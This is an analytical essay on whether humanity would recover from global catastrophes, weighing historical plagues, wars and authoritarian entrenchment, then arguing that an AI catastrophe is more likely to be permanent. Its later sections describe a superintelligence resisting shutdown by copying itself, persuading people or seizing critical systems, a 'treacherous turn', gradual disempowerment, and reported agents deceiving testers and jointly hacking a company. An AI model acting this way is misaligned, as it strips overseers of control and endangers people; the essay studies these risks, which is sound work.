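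Tension may also have some benefits, as poppinfresh acknowledges. Rival countries might invest in defenses, and they are less likely to copy each other's mistakes. Covid-19, for example, might have gone worse if every country had adopted US policy. The model leaves tension out of its total because its author couldn't tell whether tension does more harm than good.

### Whether people would learn from a catastrophe

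Beckstead accepts that surviving a catastrophe might persuade people to prepare for something worse, but he expects them to prepare mainly for catastrophes of the same kind. People often cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for better protection against pandemics, but it did much less to make anyone worry about nuclear weapons. He also thinks a disaster that kills hundreds of millions and may damage civilization permanently is an extremely great harm to accept for the sake of a warning.

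Sören Mindermann objected in the comments that the 1918 influenza was the wrong test because it wasn't a failure of global coordination. He said that many future catastrophes probably would be, and that people who had suffered from one such failure might try harder to prevent others. Beckstead replied that coordination failures have probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but those wars don't seem to have helped much with problems such as climate change.

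The record since 1918 supports both of them to some extent. The world wars led governments to create the League of Nations and then the United Nations, institutions for handling many kinds of dispute, so people did learn something general. But the League did not prevent the Second World War, and the United Nations did not prevent the nuclear arms race. Near misses have had limited effects too. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace and both sides sent up fighters, some of the American ones carrying nuclear weapons. Even so, the number of warheads in the world did not peak until 1986.

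Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of humanity than a global catastrophe would, but it should have been a clear warning about biological threats. In 2022, while many countries were still dealing with the pandemic, diplomats tried to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. According to 80,000 Hours, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered these efforts after the invasion of Ukraine had worsened relations with the West. So governments that distrust each other can fail to cooperate even after a disaster has warned them about the relevant threat. But this is only one negotiation, and countries can prepare for pandemics in many ways that don't require a treaty.

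People might also respond to a first catastrophe in ways that make a later one more likely. Liu and colleagues discuss AI surveillance that could catch someone engineering a pandemic. Governments would have a strong reason to build it after a deadly biological attack. But the same system could help a totalitarian state find its opponents, or locate a rival's nuclear forces, making a first strike more tempting.

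Even a perfect response to a first catastrophe can remove only the risk that remains. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent. If a nuclear war with survivors led every country to give up its weapons, disarmament would prevent less than 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk this century. A 0.1 percent chance that the war itself ended in permanent loss would outweigh that benefit. The benefit would be larger if disarmament lasted for many centuries. It would also be larger for a hazard with a high direct risk, which on most of the estimates discussed earlier means AI.

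### Whether a delay would make AI safer

A catastrophe might also delay dangerous technologies and give people more time to prepare for them. Whether delay is good depends on the kind of risk. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, such as the existence of large nuclear arsenals, so delay makes it worse. A transition risk comes from a change, such as the arrival of advanced AI, so delay might help if people used the time well.

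Mindermann suggested that a global catastrophe might make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely by giving institutions time to mature. In the best case, rebuilding could take a few hundred years, and social progress in that time might match that of the last few centuries. Someone who assumed that institutions would otherwise be too immature when advanced AI arrived could then see a global catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome. Mindermann called that assumption debatable and the best case fairly optimistic.

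Beckstead doubts that a delay would give people useful time to prepare. In 2015 he argued that it is very hard to prepare for a technology decades before it arrives, because nobody knows what work will be needed, and that preparation becomes easier as the technology gets closer. This argument is weaker once researchers have AI systems to study. If those researchers and their records survived a catastrophe that delayed further progress, the researchers could use the extra years much better than anyone could have in 2015.

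His other reply is stronger. A catastrophe could damage whatever has produced progress in both technology and wisdom, rather than just halting technology while wisdom kept growing. He fears that less capable and less thoughtful scientists would then build advanced AI in a violent world, under the direction of an authoritarian government. This would make them more likely to create a superintelligent system with misaligned values. He argues that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever the technical problems turn out to be.

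The catastrophe might not delay AI at all. If several armed states survived, fear of another war could make them develop military AI faster. poppinfresh argues that leaders who expect a war are more willing to make large, risky investments in weapons, and 80,000 Hours warns that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety for the sake of speed. A total collapse would delay AI much longer, but it would also make it much more likely that civilization never recovered.

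Beckstead's comparison assumes that civilization's path without a catastrophe is fairly good. He guessed that civilization would be "reasonably well-prepared" for the dangers ahead, and he contrasted AI built after a catastrophe with AI built by highly capable scientists in open societies. But the United States and China are already competing over AI, and the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. The more dangerous the present path is, the less a catastrophe could worsen it, and the more valuable a delay in building AI might be.

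A simple calculation shows how much the delay would have to achieve. Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10 percent on the present path, which is Ord's estimate, and that a catastrophe adds a 5 percent risk of permanent loss before advanced AI arrives. For humanity's prospects to be no worse overall, the later AI risk would have to fall to about 5.3 percent, since

0.95 × (1 − 0.053) ≈ 0.90

The extra time would therefore have to cut the risk from AI almost in half, in a world that had just lost at least hundreds of millions of people. If the present AI risk were below 5 percent, even eliminating it would not make up for the added danger. Only someone who thinks the risk from AI is high now, and is confident that survivors would handle it much better, could expect the delay to help on balance.

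## Whether the civilization that follows would be worse

Survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild industry and avoid a second disaster, but still lose much of the future's value if the civilization they built treated people badly and never improved. For that to happen, the catastrophe would have to weaken open societies, where people can criticize and replace their rulers, or strengthen authoritarian ones. Authoritarian rule would then have to spread until it dominated the world, and become permanent, either because technology let the rulers defeat every challenge or because no rivals remained to overthrow them.

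This setback would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. A thousand years of worldwide tyranny would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but humanity would keep most of its potential if something better eventually followed. Permanence is also the least certain step, since many free societies have collapsed and many empires have spread, but no political order has lasted forever.

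Suppose one in five global catastrophes brought a harsh order to power, one in five of those orders spread worldwide, and one in ten of those that spread became permanent. Then 0.4 percent of global catastrophes would lead to a permanent, worldwide harsh order. That is twice the superforecasters' break-even rate for natural pathogens but only about a fifth of their rate for nuclear weapons. If the chance of permanence were one in two, the figure would be 2 percent, slightly above the nuclear rate. These numbers are only illustrative, but nobody has good evidence for choosing between a one in ten and a one in two chance of permanence.

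### How a bad order could last

In the GiveWell post, Beckstead suggests that a catastrophe could stall or even reverse social progress, such as the growth of tolerance and women's equality. An authoritarian regime might then take power while science was stalled, and advanced technology might make its rule permanent.

A bad culture could also last without a dictator. Beckstead suggests that some societies reinforce openness and equality, while others might reinforce very different values. He also suggests that a single culture can dominate the world more easily as culture becomes more global. He thinks this could limit humanity's potential even if civilization later settled other star systems.

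A dictatorship would be less likely to become permanent after a total collapse, because the rulers would have to hold on until somebody developed the technology that made them impossible to remove. Rodriguez's main estimate of the time needed to regain industry was 100 to 3,700 years. If half of all harsh regimes fell each century, one in eight would last 300 years and about one in a thousand would last 1,000. A catastrophe that left technology mostly intact would be more dangerous in this respect, since the winners could start using it immediately. (AI might allow rulers to entrench themselves even without a catastrophe.)

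However, one harsh regime can replace another, and a bad practice can outlive the governments that permit it. Slavery, for example, persisted for thousands of years while states rose and fell. So how long any one regime lasts matters less than whether people's values would improve again.

### Whether people would abolish slavery a second time

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that moral progress is contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened. His main example is the abolition of slavery. A review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, explains that he values a change by multiplying its significance (how good or bad it is on average), its persistence and its contingency. If abolition was contingent, a society that returned to slavery after a catastrophe might never abolish it again.

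According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at all would have considered it unalterable. Then, in the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against it, and within a few years the movement had spread across the country.

MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that abolition was very unlikely. The slave trade was still economically strong, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery. He also thinks ideals alone could not have ended slavery, because important people had to find abolition useful. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Survivors rebuilding civilization would be unlikely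 to get the same lucky sequence of events.

Brown stresses that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, and MacAskill, as quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, says only that abolition was "at least arguably" contingent. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* argues that MacAskill plays down earlier British antislavery thought and ignores influential philosophers such as Adam Smith. If many people had already reached antislavery views by different routes, abolition depended less on one small group. But this doesn't answer Brown's claim about power, since slavery had troubled people for centuries without producing a movement to end it everywhere.

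Survivors would at least know that a society can prosper without slavery, just as they would know that engines are possible. But the moral knowledge would probably help them less than the technical knowledge, because people who want engines can benefit from instructions for building them, while slaveholders would still profit from slavery after reading about abolition.

### Whether a restart might be an improvement

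If history could easily have gone differently, it could have turned out better as well as worse. Beckstead mentions people who think modern "progress" has been bad overall because of its effects on the environment, inequality, animals and traditional cultures. They might regard a restart as neutral or even welcome, apart from the immediate deaths.

Beckstead replies that progress has been firmly positive on balance, and that people could correct many of its faults with much less harm than a global catastrophe would cause. The second point is a good reason not to want a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the civilization afterwards would be worse. It would be worse only if today's institutions are better than the ones survivors would typically build.

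History gives some reason to expect that the civilization that follows a catastrophe would be worse. Slavery was normal in most earlier civilizations and democracy was rare, so a society picked at random from the past would probably be worse than a modern democracy. But survivors would inherit modern ideas that earlier societies lacked. The right comparison is also with the future we would have had without the catastrophe, which could itself include a permanent tyranny. If a catastrophe raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 5 to 7 percent, it would be responsible for only the additional 2 percentage points.

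### What plagues did to wages and freedom

The Black Death is the best historical test, because it killed about 40 percent of Europe's people. Wages and income per person rose after the initial disruption, but the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a research review by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022).

In England, real wages rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, then fell as the population recovered. In Spain, wages rose but income per person declined, perhaps because smaller markets supported less trade. Inequality fell too. Jedwab and colleagues cite estimates that the richest tenth of Europeans held 65 to 70 percent of wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 percent by 1450, though these estimates use data from only a few places. Inequality was rising again in the sixteenth century. Some historians doubt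 that laborers found enough work at the higher wages to enjoy a golden age.

Serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and forced them to work for him, was common in western Europe in 1300 and in sharp decline by 1500. In eastern Europe, lords imposed it for the first time or strengthened it after 1500. A shortage of workers could contribute to either outcome, because it gave peasants more bargaining power but also gave lords more reason to use force. English landlords tried to hold wages down by law, but individual landlords eventually paid the going rate.

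One explanation for the difference is that western peasants could leave for towns, while eastern peasants had fewer places to go. Another, which Peters (2023) argues for in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, is that serfdom was against the interests of kings, and that nobles could impose it only where kings depended on them for money.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tests the effect of labor shortages in Estonia, using thousands of records of the work that serfs owed their lords. Three plagues struck Estonia between 1605 and 1712, and the last killed about 57 percent of the population. Deaths varied widely between neighboring manors, and Raster found no explanation in their soil, roads or earlier labor demands, so the plagues are something like a natural experiment.

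In 1732, lords demanded an average of 27.5 days' work a week for each Haken of land, roughly six hectares. A typical household farmed half a Haken, so its members owed about 14 days a week between them. By Raster's measure, lords demanded about 4.3 more days a week per Haken on a manor that had lost half its people, an increase of 16 percent. When he used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect, the increase was about 35 percent, though with a wide margin of error. For the two earlier plagues, the same loss of population raised demands by only 1 or 2 percent.

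Raster thinks coercion increased because Estonian serfs had few ways to escape. The German-speaking elite controlled access to the towns and returned runaways to each other. In a 2013 survey, people in areas where the plague had led to more forced labor still trusted others slightly less. But the order was not permanent. Serfdom ended in 1816–19, about a century after the last plague, and the elite that ran it lost most of its land in 1919 after some 700 years of dominance.

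After a modern catastrophe, a lot would depend on whether survivors could leave an abusive ruler. Empty land would make this easier, but ruined cities and food shortages would make it harder, especially if the ruler controlled the grain stores. Wages might not rise as they did in England after the Black Death, which killed people but left fields and buildings standing. A nuclear war would destroy much of what workers need. Egypt may be a closer comparison, because its farms depended on irrigation works that, like modern farms and power grids, needed constant maintenance. After the plague, too few people were left to maintain them, and real wages in Cairo fell for about a century.

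After a collapse, an authoritarian government could be better than the realistic alternative, which might be local violence. When Christians blamed Jews for the plague and attacked them, the violence was generally worse in German lands ruled by bishops or self-governing cities than in those ruled by the emperor or the leading secular princes. Jedwab and colleagues conclude that minorities without legal protection are safer under one autocrat than where power is contested.

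### World wars and smaller disasters

The world wars and the Great Depression reduced the wealth share of Europe's richest tenth from about 90 to 60 percent, a larger fall than after the Black Death. The political effects of the wars depended on who won. After 1945, West Germany, Italy and Japan became democracies, while Soviet-backed governments took over most of eastern Europe and lasted until around 1989. Beckstead notes that the Second World War could have ended less favorably, with serious consequences for social progress. The actual outcome is therefore weak evidence that the next such war would end equally well.

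Ordinary natural disasters provide many more cases to study, but researchers disagree about the results. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) compared changes in democracy from 1950 to 2020 in island countries hit by storms with changes in those that were spared. Storms lowered a common democracy score by about 4 percent in the following year. For an island with the average score of about 4.7, that is a fall of about 0.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

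Rahman and colleagues argue that governments provide disaster relief in exchange for obedience. Their main example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. He organized prompt relief under martial law and used his emergency powers to crush the opposition. By 1934 he had silenced it or driven it underground.

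Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, compared the scores of 170 countries in years with and without disasters between 1960 and 2019, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Freedom of expression and civil society participation were about 0.02 points higher in disaster years, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only in the short term. Rydén and colleagues suggest that disasters expose incompetent governments and bring citizens together to help.

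Both results may be right. Rahman and colleagues found no harmful effect in the average country that wasn't an island, and the two teams measured democracy differently. But both effects are tiny, and neither study is much evidence about a global catastrophe. Rydén and colleagues count an event that kills ten people as a disaster, while the catastrophes in the 2022 forecasting tournament would kill at least 80 million times as many. Countries struck by a disaster can also get foreign aid, which Rahman and colleagues think helps pay for the relief that keeps citizens quiet, but there might be few donors left after a global catastrophe.

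Rydén and colleagues also found that democracy tended to decline when governments declared emergencies because of armed conflict or mass protest, but not because of natural disasters. This is only a correlation, and the conflict itself, rather than the emergency declaration, could have caused the decline. Still, it gives some reason to worry more about what follows a nuclear war than about what follows a pandemic of the same size.

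### What counts as worse

Beckstead explicitly judges social progress by "utilitarian-type values". Other standards can lead to very different conclusions. Someone who cares only whether humans survive, for instance, would see no loss in what Karnofsky (2014) calls "a long-lived but limited civilization" in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*.

Let *e* be the chance that a global catastrophe eventually leads to extinction, and *p* the added chance that it leads to a permanent harsh order. Let *v* be the value of that order compared with the future humanity would otherwise have had, which has a value of 1. Leaving aside other routes, the expected share of the future's value that a catastrophe destroys is

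*e* + *p*(1 − *v*)

The table uses illustrative values of 1 percent for *e* and 2 percent for *p*.

| View of the permanent harsh order | *v* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the alternative | 1.5 | 0% |
| No loss, because humans survive | 1 | 1% |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 2% |
| Worthless | 0 | 3% |
| As bad as the alternative is good | −1 | 5% |

The superforecasters' break-even rate for nuclear weapons was 1.9 percent. Two people who accept all of these probabilities could still disagree about where most of the long-run danger from nuclear weapons comes from. Someone who counts only survival would conclude that it comes from direct extinction, while someone who thinks the harsh order is half as good as the alternative would conclude, by a narrow margin, that it comes from wars with survivors.

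Even someone who values only survival has some reason to care which kind of government wins, since an authoritarian one might handle dangerous technology worse. But a single world government, even a brutal one, would have no rival great powers to fight. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so this route adds little to the case for a dual focus unless the quality of the future matters as well as its length.

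## Why an AI catastrophe is more likely to be permanent

No political order has lasted forever, partly because rulers grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them. An AI system would not age, and a sufficiently capable one might eventually need no human helpers. AI could therefore be an exception to Beckstead's argument. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might be much less likely to recover than survivors of a pandemic or nuclear war, and people might also lose control permanently without a catastrophe on that scale.

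In the AI safety textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) give three examples of existential catastrophe from AI: advanced systems could permanently disempower humanity, keep a totalitarian regime in power forever, or kill everyone. In a footnote, they call a collapse from which humanity never recovers possible but extremely improbable. On their account, if an AI catastrophe leaves people alive but is permanent, the reason is almost always that AI systems or a regime keep power, rather than that survivors fail to rebuild.

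### A danger that might not fade

Most disasters are worst near the beginning. A pathogen that spreads only between people runs out of new hosts, fallout decays, and the smoke that causes a nuclear winter eventually leaves the air. Some effects on the climate could last much longer, but people who survive the first years can usually expect later ones to be easier.

An AI system with goals of its own might stay just as dangerous after the initial catastrophe, or become more so. Muehlhauser worried that such a system could look for people who threatened its goals. It could also replace methods that failed. Restoring electricity and radio makes a group of survivors safer after a pandemic, but doing so while a hostile AI system was still running would make the group easier to find and give the system more reason to act against it.

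The table shows how much a lasting danger affects a settlement's chance of survival. In the first row, the chance that something destroys the settlement is 20 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. In the other rows, the yearly chance stays the same. The rates are illustrative.

| Yearly danger | Survives 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, halving each year | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
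| 5%, constant | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1%, constant | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The settlement in the first row has the most dangerous first year, but it is almost safe if it survives ten years. A settlement with a constant 5 percent risk of destruction each year will probably be gone within 14 years.

War is the closest parallel among the other hazards because human enemies also adapt. But armies need food, fuel and spare parts, so a war that destroys industry makes it hard for anyone to keep fighting. An AI system would face the same limit as long as people ran the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

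In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, describes how he and two colleagues examined whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They did not consider whether it would try to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

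They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if the system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. They found pathogens more worrying, because a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the system would have to infect them or kill them another way. Vermeer writes that even after society began to collapse, extinction would require further action.

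A plague or a nuclear winter cannot take that further action, so this supports Muehlhauser's distinction. But for the distinction to hold, the AI system would have to keep working after the society that built it collapses, which is a demanding requirement.

### Why refuges would offer less protection

The calculation with survivor groups showed that scattering does little to protect people from a cause that threatens every group at once. An AI system searching for survivors would be such a cause, because whatever it learned from finding one group would help it find the next.

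An AI might not have to search for survivors to kill them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the outcome they think most likely if people rush to build AI that is smarter than humans. The AI consumes the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal, and humanity dies out in the process. Even an island that would escape the fallout from a war would not be safe from this, because the AI could use the island's resources too.

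Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same point with a comparison from Stephen Hawking. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Vermeer's team found one way this could happen to people everywhere. A few hundred million tons of certain industrial gases could make the whole Earth too hot for people. These gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and can stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

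Some people could also survive because the system was indifferent to them. A system that needed only a limited amount of land and energy might have no reason to disturb a remote island whose inhabitants were no threat to it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard scenarios in which people survive as niche cases. Whether they are right depends on how many resources the system would use, which nobody can know before building it.

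### Recovery would mean taking back control

Survivors of a pandemic would have the hard work of growing food, restoring industry and keeping the peace, but nothing would be trying to stop them. After an AI takeover, survivors might also have to defeat an opponent more capable than they are.

Rendall and colleagues think people might be unable to switch off a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It would have reason to resist, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it had. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems and use them for bargaining. Rendall and colleagues also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Shutting it down would then require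 the cooperation of people who hoped to benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop such a system would be before it became superintelligent.

If people lost control to an AI system and their first attempt to regain it failed, the loss would not have to be permanent as long as they could keep trying. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of success in the first century. If the chance stays at 10 percent in every later century, they will almost certainly succeed eventually. If it halves each century because the system keeps improving and they do not, the chance that they ever succeed is only about 19 percent. An AI takeover is therefore most likely to be permanent if the system can keep increasing its advantage.

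A system that planned ahead would also have reason to wait until it could win. Grey and Segerie discuss this as a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems well behaved during training but shows different priorities once it is capable enough. Such a system would either do nothing alarming or take over completely, so AI catastrophes that fell short of permanent loss would be rare. This may partly explain why forecasters gave AI such a high break-even rate.

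But waiting could also be risky for the system. Rendall and colleagues point out that people who feared AI was about to gain the upper hand might try to shut it down, and that the AI might expect this. Each side could then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. A system that acted early to avoid being shut down would be more likely to fail, perhaps after killing a great many people.

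### If people die out and their machines do not

Shulman distinguished the end of the human species from the end of technological civilization because there might still be a technological civilization after an AI takeover, but not after a pandemic that killed everyone.

Survivors of an AI takeover could have a worse chance of rebuilding than survivors of other catastrophes. After a nuclear war, the world's land and metals would be available to whoever could use them, and a small population could eventually grow into a large one. After an AI takeover, a working AI civilization might already be using those resources. A million people could survive on its edges for thousands of years and have almost no effect on the long-run future. The survival of a few people could therefore matter much less than it would after a pandemic, when everything later would depend on them.

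The long-run loss would then depend mainly on what the machines' civilization was like. Let *k* be the chance that it lasts, and *v* its value compared with the civilization people might otherwise have had. If a machine civilization that dies out counts for nothing, the expected share of the future's value that is lost is

1 − *kv*

Suppose *k* is 80 percent. If the machines spend their existence on something worthless, *v* is 0 and the loss is total, as it would be after a pandemic that killed everyone. If their civilization is a quarter as good as ours might have been, *v* is 0.25 and the loss is 80 percent. Their civilization could also be worse than nothing, as in the futures Grey and Segerie discuss in which trillions of artificial minds suffer. If *v* were −0.5, the loss would be 140 percent.

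Some writers are more hopeful about *v*. Rendall and colleagues mention the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. They reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would agree on moral questions, and that a system might understand what was right without caring about it. The formula also assumes that a good life counts equally whoever lives it. Someone who cares specifically about humans would consider human extinction a total loss, whatever replaced humanity.

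Shulman's distinction therefore makes recovery look less likely after an AI takeover than after other disasters, but it leaves open how bad the permanent outcome would be.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system planning to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because economies and governments need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

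If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human workers and managers would lose business to companies that didn't. As wages disappeared, most people would lose their influence as consumers. Governments would raise more of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which often respond less to their people because they depend on them less.

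These changes would reinforce each other. For example, a government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against the protection, and they could spend more as they replaced more workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder, people are comfortable and may be richer than ever, but they no longer decide where the economy or the state is heading. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to produce and share remarkable art but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the more extreme, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction.

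In this account the deaths, if there are any, come last. Beckstead's argument is about a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss, but here the permanent loss might come decades before any catastrophe, or without one. The formula for total risk needs another term to include it:

total risk = P(E) + P(C) × r + P(D)

The 2022 tournament's questions about catastrophe and extinction both counted deaths, so they give no estimate of the probability of a permanent loss of control that kills too few people to count as a global catastrophe. If that probability were even 0.5 percent by 2100, it would exceed the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI.

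It is less clear whether the loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past abusive systems all needed people to run them, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system run by machines would not have that limit. A country that tried to return decisions to people would also fall behind its competitors.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test, under which a loss is existential only when no realistic way of reversing it remains. Handing decisions to AI, even on a large scale, does not meet this test as long as people can still replace the systems or change the rules.

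Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and in them people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political movements and major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds.

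Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organize, and they answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. That explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail everywhere. A slow process also gives people many chances to reverse it while they still have jobs, votes and armies. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a plausible way to lose control for a long time, but the argument that the loss would be permanent is weaker than it is for a takeover by a superintelligence.

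### Power in the hands of a few people

AI could make a human dictatorship permanent too. Taking over a country normally requires many accomplices, any of whom might expose the plot. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a plot that needs 500 people stays secret less than 1 percent of the time, while one that needs ten stays secret about 90 percent of the time. If AI systems could do the work of the other 490, a coup would be much easier to organize.

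Holding power would also be easier. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do it, which limits how badly a ruler can treat them and their families. Automated police and soldiers would have no families to protect and might never refuse orders. A government with good enough surveillance could also find the organizers of a revolt before it started. AI systems might even keep enforcing a dictator's instructions after the dictator's death.

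A dictatorship in one country could still fall to a foreign enemy. To last indefinitely, it would probably have to dominate the world, or every other powerful country would have to be much like it. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or building a perfect missile defense. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them, and that others expect spies to steal the technology before any lead mattered much. If the skeptics are right, AI might protect rulers from their own people without enabling any one of them to dominate the world.

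Better methods of controlling AI would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which happens because AI does not reliably obey people. But they could also make AI more useful to a would-be dictator, since a lasting human dictatorship needs obedient AI. Preventing both would require limits on who can give the AI orders.

### What has to be true

The argument for sudden, permanent loss of control has three premises: that AI systems become capable enough to defeat human resistance, that the systems or the people directing them have goals that conflict with human interests, and that everyone else fails to stop them in time.

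On the first premise, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that systems as general as humans would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Others expect slower change. Rendall and colleagues note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they affect the world.

The second premise is harder to judge because training rewards a system's behavior without revealing the reasons for it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This estimate covers only whether such AI would emerge, not whether it would succeed in gaining power. Also in 2023, Hadshar reviewed the evidence and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking was a large existential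 risk or that it was no risk at all.

Money and rivalry make the third premise more plausible. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that investors spend enormous sums making AI more capable, while nobody spends tens of billions of dollars creating superviruses. Rendall and colleagues add that governments that believe they are in a race may neglect safety to win it.

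Someone who gave these premises probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of such a loss at 6 percent. Doubts about the premises are good reasons to think a takeover unlikely, but much weaker reasons to expect people to recover if one happened.

They also affect how many AI catastrophes would be of this kind. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could kill hundreds of millions of people without any AI system gaining power, and survivors would face much the same problems as after any other pandemic. Suppose 2 percent of such catastrophes end in permanent loss, compared with 80 percent of those in which an AI system or an AI-backed ruler keeps control. For r to reach the superforecasters' break-even rate of 22 percent, an AI system or AI-backed ruler would have to keep control in about a quarter of the AI catastrophes with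 survivors. For r to reach the AI experts' 33 percent, the share would have to be about two-fifths.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Rendall and colleagues cite recent evidence relevant to some of these premises, including cases in which AI systems deceived people or knowingly broke rules to obtain a reward. They also report that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior as a result. This makes good behavior in tests less reassuring, since a treacherous turn would depend on the same ability.

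In one of the rule-breaking cases that Rendall and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents, working together, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, each published a report on the incident in August 2026. METR's investigation covered how the agents reasoned and collaborated.

Agents that cooperate in breaking rules are presumably harder to contain than a single agent acting alone. But breaking rules to obtain a reward is very different from seeking lasting control over people.

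Vermeer's team listed four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction, and they are a useful standard for this evidence. The system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support. (An AI takeover that left people alive would not need the first.)

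The evidence is strongest for persuasion and concealment. Besides the cases of deception, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But outperforming human experts in a study is presumably much easier than persuading people to help overthrow their own government.

The evidence for the other requirements is thin. Agents have broken into a company's computers, which shows that they can get into systems they were never meant to access, but most weapons and factories still need people to operate them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole sequence. The last step has the least evidence, since nobody has shown that AI systems can keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people. Until they can, a system that killed most of humanity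 would probably destroy its own means of survival.

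## AI catastrophes that people could recover from

Not every AI catastrophe would be a takeover. After an AI-designed pandemic, or a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm, the survivors would still control whatever was left. How far AI is an exception to Beckstead's argument therefore depends partly on what share of AI catastrophes would be takeovers.

Estimates of the danger from AI often don't distinguish catastrophes that people could recover from and those they couldn't. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

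### Who would be in control afterwards

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates misuse, where people choose to do harm, from accidents such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. Its main near-term examples of misuse are biological weapons and cyberattacks. People would still be in charge after either kind of attack, and after a biological attack they might have AI to help them. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued that AI could make countermeasures easier to develop, though Hadshar records the team's caveat that mass-producing vaccines would take time. A cyberattack would kill mainly by cutting off power, water and food.

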